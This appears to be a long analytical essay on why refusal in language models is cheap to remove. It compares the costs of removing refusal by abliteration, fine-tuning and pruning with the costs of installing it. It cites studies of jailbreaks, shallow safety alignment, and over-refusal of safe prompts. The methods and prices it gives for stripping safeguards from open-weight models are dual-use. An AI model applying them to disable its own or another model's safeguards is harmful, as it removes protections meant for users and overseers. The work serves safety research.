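Reading the refusal direction as a matter of style explains part of its effect. The direction seems to push the model towards "No" even when "No" is not a refusal, so it may carry little more than an instruction to answer negatively. But if this reading is right, the edited model should give vague or evasive answers, and Yoon and colleagues found that its answers were more informative, at least on harmless requests. Checking for evasive answers to harmful requests would be a better test, but refusal rates usually miss them.

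Little evidence suggests that removing refusal also removes a drive to avoid harm. The best evidence is the edited models' extra optimism and fuller answers to borderline requests, but both have simpler explanations. However, researchers have mostly tested the models' knowledge and whether they answer, and such a drive would show up in which actions the models take when several are available.

A direct test would give the original model, the edited model, and models with random edits of the same size a harmless goal that they could reach faster by hurting someone. The random edits would control for the general damage that editing can cause. If only the refusal edit made models take the harmful route more often, it would have weakened something much more like a drive. If all the models avoided the harmful route equally often, whatever made them avoid it would lie outside the refusal direction.

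## How much cheaper is removal than installation, counted fairly?

If refusal is a separate step between recognizing harm and answering, we can compare the cost of adding that step with the cost of removing it. The usual comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets the cost of one edit against everything a developer spends on safety. Arditi and colleagues put the edit at under $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model, but that figure leaves out the research that made the edit possible. The developer's safety spending also covers much more than training the model to refuse.

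### The price of removal

Fine-tuning was already a cheap way to remove refusal before anyone did it by deleting a direction. In October 2023, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish) reported undoing the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models with one GPU and a budget of less than $200. The fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model refused about 1% of requests on two refusal benchmarks. In July 2024, *Badllama 3* put the cost of fine-tuning away refusal at under $0.50 for Llama 3 8B and under $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version. It estimates that the GPU time needed to remove refusal fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

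Closed models can be cheap to alter too, if the company lets customers fine-tune them. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples compromised a GPT model, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service.

These prices are upper limits for different models, so we can't use them to rank the methods. Nothing in them suggests that abliteration needs less computing than fine-tuning. Its advantage is that it doesn't require collecting harmful answers to train on.

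The edit is also small in the sense that the refusal direction takes up little storage. In a large model whose residual stream is 8,192 numbers wide, the direction is a list of 8,192 numbers. At two bytes each, they take up about 16 kilobytes, while 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes. Arditi and colleagues used 320 prompts per model to find and choose a direction. Every prompt gives a reading of all 8,192 coordinates, so the average for each coordinate comes from 128 readings.

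Applying the direction changes far more than 8,192 numbers. Weight orthogonalization alters the embedding matrix and two output matrices in every layer, or 161 matrices in a model with 80 layers. A single 8,192-by-8,192 matrix has about 67 million entries, and the edit changes nearly all of them. But the editor can compute every change from the direction and the existing weights alone.

These prices exclude the research that produced the method, which took months and built on earlier work on steering. People who edit a model today don't pay for that research, and those who download an abliterated model get the edit for free as well. The fine-tuning in *Badllama 3* produces an add-on file of under 100 megabytes, which anyone can attach to their own copy of Llama 3.

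Removal may cost more for some newer models. Young gave several removal methods the same search budget on older and newer releases from the same developers. After direction-based removal, the newer releases' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than their predecessors'. With a method that does not assume a refusal direction, the range was 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Because the budget was fixed, we don't know what it would cost to remove the remaining refusal, but we shouldn't assume that $5 still buys the same result.

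### What developers pay for

Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes three stages of safety training. Meta first gathered adversarial prompts with safe example replies and added them to the ordinary demonstrations. It then trained a separate reward model for safety and collected harder adversarial prompts for reinforcement learning. Finally, it put a safety instruction before the prompt, had the model write replies, and trained the model to give those replies without the instruction.

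The last stage needs little human labor, because the model writes its own training examples. The earlier stages need people to think of attacks, write safe replies, and look for harder attacks once the easy ones fail. Lermen and colleagues say Meta "invested heavily in safety training", including extensive red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

Developers do not seem to publish separately what it costs them to make a model refuse, and it would be hard to work out because the same training runs also teach the model to be helpful. The cost of red-teaming is also hard to divide, because it supplies training data but also checks whether the training worked, which a developer would need to do however little the training cost.

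A fair comparison excludes pre-training, because installing refusal and removing it both start from a model that can already read a request and write an answer.

### Refusal on a small budget

Adding a basic tendency to refuse takes little data and compute. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used two GPUs to fine-tune three base models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca mixed with 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Without safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Its replies became less harmful with only 100 safety examples, and much less harmful with 500 to 1,000. Its other abilities hardly changed. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, it scored 77.16% without safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

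The safety examples were cheap partly because they drew on work others had already paid for. The harmful questions came from a public collection, for which hired workers had tried to get harmful replies out of a model. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had already trained to refuse, wrote most of the refusals. Bianchi and colleagues were largely copying refusal from one model to another. Their costs are like those of someone who uses a published removal method, and it would be unfair to compare them with the cost of developing refusal training.

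After training on 2,000 safety examples, the model also gave over-cautious replies to more than half of 50 safe prompts, such as how to kill weeds. The training also generalized poorly across wording. Models trained to decline harmful questions obeyed harmful instructions more often than models trained to decline harmful instructions. Bianchi and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, but they expected experts to find ways around the training.

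It is possible to add selective refusal without changing any weights. Adding a refusal vector to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests as well, so Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used another vector to decide when to add it. They computed this condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and the same number of harmless ones. While the model runs, software measures how closely the activation h aligns with the condition vector. If the result falls on the harmful side of a threshold, the software adds the refusal vector v, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

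h′ = h + αv for prompts that meet the condition, and h′ = h for all others

In Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, this raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. A Qwen model went from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% on harmless ones. For comparison, Meta's Llama 2 13B refused 88.4% of the same harmful prompts and 3% of the harmless ones. Lee and colleagues say that most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat, and that finding the right layer and threshold takes most of that time.

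These results don't show that an hour's work can replace Meta's safety training. The harmful test prompts covered the same categories as the prompts used to build the condition vector, and the harmless ones were everyday Alpaca instructions, so few were probably borderline cases. The models had also already been through post-training, and the method uses what they learned there. Anyone who runs the model can also leave out the extra software.

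Lee and colleagues also used their method in reverse, subtracting the refusal vector only for chosen categories of prompt. Someone who wants a model to discuss sex but still refuse to plan crimes needs a condition vector and a threshold, just like someone who wants to add refusals. Ordinary abliteration avoids this work because it is meant to make the model answer everything, so it doesn't need to distinguish between prompts. Refusing everything is just as simple, since a program could do it without a language model by sending the same apology in reply to every message.

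### What the base model already has

Some of what refusal training seems to install is already present in the base model. When Qi and colleagues tested base models, nearly a third of Llama 2's replies to harmful instructions were harmless, even though the model had no safety training. Some of these replies may have been refusals, but others may have been incoherent or off topic.

Bianchi and colleagues found something similar in the model they had fine-tuned without safety examples. It gave safe replies, often disagreeing, when asked whether it agreed with a hateful or controversial claim, but it produced unsafe text when told to write in support of one. The safety examples may therefore mainly have taught models to respond to instructions in a similar way to how they already responded to questions about their opinion.

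This makes it less surprising that a few hundred examples can install refusal. That would be very few for teaching a model what harm is and how to turn down a request, but it may be plenty for connecting abilities the model already has. The compute and data that produced those abilities were used in pre-training.

### Putting refusal back

Restoring refusal can take about as little compute as removing it. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmful examples, then on a single example of a refusal. The share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered rose from 1.5% to 95.5% after the harmful training, then fell to 0% after the refusal example. For Mistral 7B, the share rose from 23.6% to 98.5%, then fell to 16.4%. In the main comparison, which used Llama 2 7B, restoring refusal took one or two minutes of GPU time.

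They searched 256 candidates for the best example, and the choice made some difference. The best were general refusals to help someone get around security, which brought Llama 2 7B from 95.2% to nearly zero. Refusals about a particular kind of harm left the figure between 0.6% and 16.4%, so even a poorly chosen example produced most of the drop.

These results count only replies to harmful requests, so they do not measure over-refusal. The repaired models still did well at mathematics and at writing database queries, so they had not begun to refuse everything. But those tasks do not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the kind that Bianchi and colleagues' models wrongly refused.

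Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal unintentionally. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, and both models then answered most harmful requests. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the share of harmful requests answered back to 0%. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, it took 50. Forcing replies to open with an apology also helped without further training, cutting harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of the Llama model.

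Both studies repaired models that had lost their refusals through fine-tuning. Abliterated models might behave differently, because the edit stops their components from writing along the refusal direction. Further training can change those weights again, so nothing obvious prevents it from restoring refusal. But nobody seems to have measured how many examples that would take.

The closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who report that conditional steering increased refusals of harmful prompts in all seven models they tested. One of these, NeuralDaredevil, appears to derive from an abliterated model, since they cite a blog post on abliteration as its source. However, the software adds the refusal vector directly to the activations, so the result doesn't show that NeuralDaredevil had regained any ability to produce a refusal signal itself.

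In practice, people rarely need to repair an abliterated model. If they want one that refuses, they can usually download the original.

### Refusal that survives further training

The experiments so far mostly measure nominal refusal, which is how often a model declines harmful requests in an ordinary test. Robust refusal also has to withstand attacks and changes to the model. Guo and colleagues' results show that a nominal score can be a poor measure of robustness. Before the ordinary fine-tuning, they trained each model on either 256 or about 10,000 extra safety examples, with refusals written by GPT-4o. They then compared these versions with the original chat model.

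| Model and extra safety examples | Harmful requests answered at first | After 100 ordinary examples, full fine-tuning | After 100 ordinary examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% |

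Full fine-tuning can change every weight, whereas LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additions.

Both sets of safety examples seem to have worked perfectly at first. After full fine-tuning, the version of Llama with 10,000 examples answered 26 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the version with 256. In Qwen, about 40 times as much data made a difference of only 5 points, and both versions ended up worse than the original chat model. The larger set also lowered Llama's score on the MMLU exam questions from 68.6% to 63.1% before any ordinary fine-tuning began.

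Some of the refusals lost in full fine-tuning may be a result of general damage to the model. The MMLU score of the Llama model with 256 safety examples fell from 66.5% to 52.5%, although Guo and colleagues describe the loss of other abilities as comparatively limited. With LoRA, the same model kept its MMLU score but still answered 24.5% of harmful requests, up from zero. How fragile refusal looks depends heavily on the fine-tuning method.

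The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of more varied safety training, because all 10,000 examples were harmful prompts with explicit refusals. A developer that spends more would normally also pay for harder attacks and borderline cases. We can conclude that adding more refusals of the same kind gave limited protection.

### Comparing like with like

The table below compares similar kinds of change. The marginal cost is what it takes to change one more model once the method and data exist.

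| Comparison | Removal | Installation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket change, marginal cost | Deleting the direction, under $5 for a 70B model | Adding the same direction | Little or none |
| Selective change, marginal cost | Subtracting a refusal vector for chosen categories | Adding it for harmful prompts, usually within an hour | Small on easy test prompts, unmeasured on borderline ones |
| Nominal refusal, marginal cost | Fine-tuning, under $0.50 for Llama 3 8B | One to 50 examples to restore it, a few hundred to add it | Small |
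| First-time cost | Research to find a method | Annotation, reward models and red-teaming | Probably large, but unmeasured |
| Robust refusal in an open-weight model | One successful edit or training run | No method with reliable assurances | Large |

The familiar contrast between a $5 edit and an expensive safety program compares the marginal cost of removing refusal across the board with the first-time cost of training a model to refuse selectively. Both figures can be right, but their ratio does not measure how much easier refusal is to remove than to install. To measure that, a developer would have to report what it spent to reach a given rate of refusal on harmful requests and a given rate of over-refusal, separately from its spending on helpfulness. Someone would then have to work out the cost of removing refusal from the same model, including any damage to its other abilities.

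The gap in robustness does not depend on those missing figures. Removal isn't robust either, since one refusal example can reverse the effect of 100 harmful ones. But once a developer publishes the weights, the people who download them decide which change comes last. An editor who wants an uncensored model has no reason to add the refusal example, while the developer's training has to withstand whatever the editor tries. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found no method that reliably achieves this, so we can't yet say what resources robust refusal would require.

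## Why is refusal so cheap to remove?

Deleting one direction stops most refusals in many models, and the person doing it doesn't need to know which requests the model would have refused. Some explanations for this would apply to any behavior that depends on telling cases apart, while others depend on how developers currently train refusal and might stop being true if the training changed. An explanation of why fine-tuning removes refusal may also not explain why abliteration does.

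### Removal needs less information

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. It gives each request a harmfulness score and refuses if the score is above a threshold. If every harmful request scores above the threshold and every harmless one scores below it, the model correctly refuses 100 requests and answers the other 900.

An editor can stop the refusals by disabling this gate, without knowing the threshold or any of the scores. Making the model always refuse takes just as little knowledge, but the model then wrongly refuses 900 harmless requests. Refusing the right requests requires both the score and a well-chosen threshold.

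We can measure the difference in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. "Answer everything" and "refuse everything" need no information about individual requests. Without a score, a developer would have to list which 100 of the 1,000 requests to refuse. There are about 2⁴⁶⁴ ways to choose them, so the list takes about 464 bits. With a score that ranks the requests perfectly, the developer only has to choose one of 1,001 positions for the threshold, which takes about 10 bits.

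Nearly all of the information is therefore in the score. Base models seem to have much of it already, since their activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ before any refusal training, so training may mainly have to set a threshold and connect the score to a refusal. But this weakens the argument, because 10 bits is not much more than zero, and the gap is large only if we count what the model learned in pre-training.

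In practice, the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. Suppose a threshold of 5 makes the model refuse 95 of the harmful requests and 45 of the harmless ones, while a threshold of 7 makes it refuse 80 and 9. The developer has to decide which mistakes are worse, and needs borderline examples to find out what each threshold does. An editor can skip this work if they want no refusals at all, but not if they want to keep some. The argument depends on the difference between a blanket rule and a selective one, so it holds however a developer trains the model.

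This doesn't explain why the refusal mechanism is easy to find, or why the model still works without it. If a model used the same weights to refuse and to answer, someone editing it would need a lot of information to remove refusal and keep the ability to answer.

### One link that many signals pass through

Experiments on the refusal direction suggest that refusal passes through a bottleneck in the model. How easily an editor can exploit this depends on how the steps that produce a refusal are arranged. Suppose there are three steps in sequence: recognizing the harm, passing the signal on, and writing the refusal. If each step works for 98% of harmful requests, and failures are independent, the model refuses about 94% of them. Disabling any one step reduces that rate to zero.

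Suppose the model has three independent routes to refusal, each of which catches 90% of harmful requests. Together they miss 0.1%. If someone disables one route, the model still refuses 99% of harmful requests, and with two disabled it refuses 90%.

In chat models, many components seem to produce the refusal signal, so switching off a few attention heads did not stop Llama 2 from refusing. But the signal then seems to travel along one direction. To block that direction, Arditi and colleagues make a rank-one change to each weight matrix, meaning everything the change contributes to the matrix's output lies along a single direction.

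A prompt can apparently disrupt the step from recognizing harm to refusing, near the same place that removing the refusal direction does. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without fully reversing the model's internal signal of harmfulness, so the model still represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse it.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions, and deleting any one of them suppressed some refusals. If the directions were fully separate routes to refusal, deleting one should have left the others working. Refusal therefore seems to depend partly on each direction, which is compatible with a bottleneck. But deleting four together worked better than deleting one, so the routes are probably separate to some extent.

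None of this explains why training would produce a bottleneck. Part of the reason may be that any model has to begin its reply somehow, so its signals about a request must combine into a choice between answering and declining. But they don't have to combine along a single direction, and some newer models still refuse often after someone removes one.

### Training that changes the first words

If the opening of a reply largely determines the rest, training can make a model look safe by changing the opening alone. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. Their main evidence is the test described earlier, in which base models with no safety training gave very few harmful replies when the researchers forced them to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

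With "I apologize" alone, the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma still gave harmful replies to about 14% of the instructions, far more than with the longer opening. A reply that starts with an apology can still go on to answer, which is unlikely after "I cannot". The chat models rely heavily on such openings. Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

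Their token-by-token comparison shows how deep the training went. Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the 330 harmful instructions, and measured how differently each chat model and its base model predicted the next token of those answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the chat model gives a token w the probability p(w) and the base model gives it q(w), the divergence is

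D = sum over all tokens w of p(w) × ln(p(w) / q(w))

Suppose that only two openings are possible. The chat model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the answer 0.1, and the base model does the reverse. Then

D = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

If, further into the answer, the chat model gives two continuations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the base model gives each 0.5, the divergence is only about 0.02. The real models showed a similar pattern, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

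The same pattern helps explain why fine-tuning removes refusal so quickly. Training adjusts a model in proportion to how badly it predicts the target text. A chat model gives a compliant opening to a harmful request a very low probability, so the first tokens produce the largest errors and the largest adjustments. A token with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a token with a probability of 0.5. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, in batches of 64. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six.

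However, we would expect a high divergence at the start of any reply that begins with a decision, even if the model did a lot of processing to reach it. The measurements show where training changes the text, but not how much processing produced the change. The chat models' failure to recover after a harmful opening is stronger evidence, since a model with a lasting tendency to avoid harmful content should break off after producing some of it.

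Later work supports the importance of a response's first words. In 2026, Guo and colleagues found that forcing a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model to begin with an apology also restored most of the refusals it had lost in fine-tuning. It is less clear whether this result applies to models like GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to give partial or general answers when a full one would be unsafe. Such a model can begin helpfully and still leave out the harmful part, so its safety can't depend on its first words alone.

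Shallow alignment fits well with the bottleneck. The refusal direction carries its signal at the last tokens of the prompt, just before the model begins its response, so deleting the direction may work largely by changing the first words. Shallow alignment depends on current training, in which demonstrations hardly ever show a model starting a harmful answer and then stopping.

### A small part of the model

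Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, asked how much of a model refusal depends on. They studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They wanted to find the weights that matter for refusing but not for anything else, and they started by estimating how much each weight contributes to a given behavior:

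importance = |weight × gradient|

The gradient is the rate at which the model's error on a set of examples changes as a weight changes. Multiplying the weight by its gradient estimates how much the error would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 has an importance of 0.1. The researchers averaged this score separately over refusals of harmful requests and replies to ordinary instructions. They then selected the weights that ranked high for refusal but not for ordinary use.

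Setting less than 3% of the weights to zero raised the share of harmful requests the 7-billion-parameter model didn't refuse from zero to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six standard benchmarks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. When the researchers skipped the exclusion step and removed the weights with the highest refusal scores, accuracy fell to about 35%, because many of those weights are also used for ordinary tasks.

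Most of the model's weight matrices have a rank of up to 4,096, meaning their outputs can vary along that many independent directions. They also found that removing fewer than 100 of these directions, about 2.5%, had a similar effect. In one case, they removed six directions important for refusal while protecting the 96 most important for ordinary use. The model then failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests, and its accuracy stayed at 58%.

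Judging by these percentages, refusal seems to occupy a small, separable part of the model, but 3 percent of 7 billion is still about 210 million weights. The researchers also didn't measure how many weights another learned behavior would need, so we can't say that refusal is unusually concentrated. Whether a change is small also depends on the measure. Abliteration changes each matrix by only one dimension, far fewer than 100, but it alters nearly every number in the matrix.

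Recognizing harmful requests seems to involve much more of the model. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads, and over half could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95% accuracy. But removing the heads with the best classifiers stopped refusals less effectively than removing the selected weights. These results fit the idea that information about harm is available throughout the model, but only a small part of the model uses it to trigger refusal.

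Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety and fine-tuned the rest on harmless Alpaca examples. This still weakened refusal, so the size of the safety-critical part does not explain why fine-tuning works.

| Weights frozen | Harmful requests not refused after 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
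| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped somewhat against fine-tuning on 10 examples but hardly at all with 100, even when the researchers froze two-thirds of the weights. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the existing safety mechanism, so it can remove refusal without changing that mechanism.

*NeuroBreak* (2025), which presents a system for studying jailbreaks, reports that updating only a model's safety neurons made it more resistant to jailbreaks while preserving its general abilities. Updating these neurons on successful jailbreaks took less than a minute for an 8-billion-parameter model and about a minute for a 70-billion-parameter one. This offers some support for the idea that a small part of the model controls refusal, since strengthening refusal through that part should then be quick as well. But if the part's small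 size makes refusal easy to adjust in either direction, that size can't by itself explain why removing refusal would be easier than installing it.

### Abilities that training leaves in place

A chat model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock usually still contains the information. Someone removing the refusal therefore only has to disable whatever blocks the answer, without teaching the model anything new. Two studies from 2024 examined how training can suppress a behavior without deleting what produces it.

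Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium, a small early OpenAI model, to write less toxic text. Each MLP in the model has thousands of neurons that respond to patterns in the residual stream. When a neuron responds, it adds a fixed vector to the stream, which makes some words more likely. The researchers found neurons whose vectors promoted insults and obscenities, then trained the model on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one not. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model.

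Training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts that tend to produce toxic text. Yet the model's weights hardly changed, including the vectors that promote toxic words. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its values before training. The toxic neurons responded less strongly because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream, which moved it away from the patterns that activate those neurons.

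Suppose a toxic neuron responds with a strength of 3 before training. The shift reduces this to 0.3, so the neuron adds little of its vector to the stream. But multiplying the neuron's sensitivity to its pattern by ten returns its response to 3. Lee and colleagues did this to just seven neurons, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before training. The model did not get worse at predicting ordinary text.

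The experiment is a clear example of a suppressed ability, but we can't assume that refusal training works through the same kind of shift. GPT-2 medium is far smaller than a modern chat model, and it was trained to avoid toxic words rather than to decline requests. Its training data contained no refusals.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied something closer to refusal. They built an artificial language in which each input combines a task with an object, imitating requests such as "design a bicycle" and "design a bomb", where neither the task nor the object alone makes the request harmful. They trained small transformers to carry out the tasks, then to produce a single "null" token for the unsafe combinations. For the second step, they used three methods: imitation of the desired output, DPO, and a form of unlearning that also penalizes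 the undesired output.

To see what the safety training added, they subtracted the weights before it from the weights after it:

ΔW = W after − W before

All three methods produced a small change that strongly affected unsafe inputs and barely affected safe ones. The change also moved the unsafe activations in directions that the layer had used little before. For example, if the original layer writes mostly along the first coordinate, the change might write along the second. A safe input then still gives something like (2, 0), while an unsafe one gives (2, 3), and later layers can use the second coordinate to produce the null token.

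The researchers then scaled this change up and down, using

W = W before + α × ΔW

The factor α scales the change that safety training made to the model. With α at 0, the model behaves as it did before safety training, and with α at 1, it behaves as it did afterwards. Values above 1 made a model trained by imitation more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs. Safety training had worked like an addition that the researchers could strengthen or weaken. Subtracting everything that fine-tuning changed always restores the earlier model, so it is more informative that the change was selective, which means that reversing it would do little harm to performance on safe inputs.

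These experiments may also help explain the bottleneck. As safety training went on, the activations for unsafe inputs became much more concentrated along one direction, which eventually accounted for nearly 62% of their variance, compared with about 12% for safe inputs. This is probably because the model had to give the same output for every unsafe input, so it no longer had to distinguish between them. Real refusals are more varied than a single null token, but stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" have a similar effect. If this explanation is right, a model that learns to respond differently to different harmful requests should have a less pronounced bottleneck. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

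Jain and colleagues found similar clusters of activations in Llama 2 and Llama 3. But they compared Meta's base models with its chat models. The chat models had been through all of Meta's post-training, so some of the differences may have come from learning to follow instructions rather than learning to refuse.

In the synthetic models, successful jailbreaks had activations much like those of safe inputs, and Jain and colleagues concluded that the model processes a jailbreak as if it were safe. But Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that some jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. They argue that earlier researchers, including Jain and colleagues, treated refusal and harmfulness as the same signal. A jailbroken model's activations may resemble those for a safe request only in the part that controls refusal.

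There are two reasons to expect training to leave abilities in place. First, Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes are small because DPO and similar methods penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point. Second, developers want to keep most of the knowledge involved. To help chemistry students, a model needs the same knowledge that it should refuse to give poisoners. A developer could remove some dangerous knowledge entirely, but any model that refuses selectively will still contain much of what it refuses to give.

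### The pull of pre-training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that fine-tuning tends to return a model to what it learned in pre-training, a tendency they call elasticity. Pre-training uses far more data than safety training, so they expect a model that is trained further to lose what it learned in safety training first.

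Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts the next token well can store the text in fewer bits, so we can measure how well it has learned a dataset by how far it compresses it. Under certain assumptions, they show that when a small amount of new data disturbs a model, its compression of each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force F stretches both, so

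F = k₁ × stretch₁ = k₂ × stretch₂

where k₁ and k₂ are the stiffnesses of the springs. Here stiffness corresponds to the amount of data. If the pre-training data is 1,000 times as large as the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data changes 1,000 times as much.

The theory simplifies training by considering one model that compresses all of the datasets together. In practice, developers train on the datasets in order, and the most recent data can have a large influence regardless of its size. Ji and colleagues also had to assume a particular distribution for the data, and they call this assumption the theory's main limitation.

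They first tested whether fine-tuning moves a model back to an earlier version more easily than forward to a later one. They fine-tuned three Llama base models on one dataset at a time and saved three successive versions of each. They then trained earlier versions on replies from later ones, and vice versa. The training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. With Llama 2 7B and the everyday instructions in Alpaca, for example, it was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards between the first two versions. With safety data, the gap was much smaller, at 0.273 backwards and 0.281 forwards. The two directions used different target texts, so the backward loss could be lower because the earlier versions wrote more predictable replies, even without a pull towards pre-training.

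In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe replies started out safer, but their safety declined faster when the unsafe training began. The decline then slowed, which they interpret as the model approaching its pre-trained state. They found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, so it is not limited to safety. The pattern was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

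A model that starts out safer may lose safety faster at first simply because it has more to lose. Unsafe replies also produce larger errors in a model that has learned to avoid them, and larger errors lead to larger changes. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to single training examples and finds that those with large gradients, where the model's predictions differ most from the target, cause most of the reversion. This is compatible with elasticity, but it also fits the simpler explanation suggested by Qi and colleagues' results, in which the size of the errors is enough to explain the reversion without any special pull.

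Guo and colleagues found mixed results. Their chat models lost most of their refusals after full fine-tuning on harmless instructions, as we would expect if any disturbance made a model revert. But 10,000 extra safety examples protected the models more than 256 did, whereas Ji and colleagues found that more safety training led to a larger fall. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Guo and colleagues did not train on unsafe replies.

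Refusal can also return very easily. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one example of a refusal largely undid training on 100 harmful examples. If models always moved more readily towards pre-training, restoring refusal should have been much harder. Elasticity might still explain the result, since the harmful examples were now the smaller body of data and so would be lost first. But the theory would then predict a return to whatever the model learned from the most data, which need not be unsafe.

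### Which explanations compete

Reversion to pre-training can't explain abliteration, because weight orthogonalization involves no further training. The bottleneck explains abliteration well but matters less for fine-tuning, which can apparently bypass it.

| Explanation | Deleting a direction | Fine-tuning | Depends on current training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less information | Explains why the editor needs no threshold | Same | No |
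| Bottleneck | Explains why one edit is enough | Helps at most | Probably |
| Changes to the first words | Explains part of the effect | Explains the speed | Yes |
| Small safety-critical part | Explains why little else suffers | Poorly, since freezing it fails | Probably |
| Suppressed abilities | Explains why good answers appear | Same | Only partly |
| Reversion to pre-training | Does not apply | Possible | No, if the theory is right |

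Most of these explanations are compatible, and several may describe the same process at different points. Refusal training needs only a small change to connect abilities the base model already has, and training on stock refusals tends to make the model handle all harmful requests alike. The result is a single direction inside the model and a fixed opening in the text of its refusals. Because the training leaves everything else in place, the model can answer harmful requests as soon as that connection is broken.

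Wei and colleagues found that refusal depended on a small region of weights, while Lee and colleagues found that training had changed weights in nearly every layer. These findings may not conflict, because training could change weights slightly throughout a model even if only a few of those weights were essential. The two studies also looked at different models and behaviors.

Reversion is more of a rival to Qi and colleagues' account, at least as an explanation of fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues argue that refusal is fragile because it is a small addition to a much larger body of learning, while Qi and colleagues argue that training put it in the wrong place, the first few words of the response. If the amount of data matters, refusals of a different kind should help little unless there are many more of them, and including safe behavior in pre-training should help. If placement matters, a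 modest number of better-designed examples should make a clear difference. A study Young cites offers some support for the first view, since a 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted abliteration best when its developers had used a full recipe for safety during pre-training. This support is only indirect because abliteration isn't fine-tuning.

Differences between models suggest that training has a large effect on how easy refusal is to remove. Young describes a comparison of 24 open models in which safety-training methods and architecture, rather than size, best predicted how much deleting a direction reduced refusals. If the general argument about information fully explained why removal is easy, we would expect models to differ less.

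Young's comparison of older and newer releases gives only partial support for the idea that developers of newer models have spread refusal over more dimensions. If refusal had spread, a method that changes many dimensions should lose less of its effect on the newer releases than methods that delete one or a few directions. It did for Gemma and OLMo, but for Qwen it lost more of its effect than the other methods did. Young also points out that the methods differ in more than the number of dimensions they change, and ran the broader method only once on each model.

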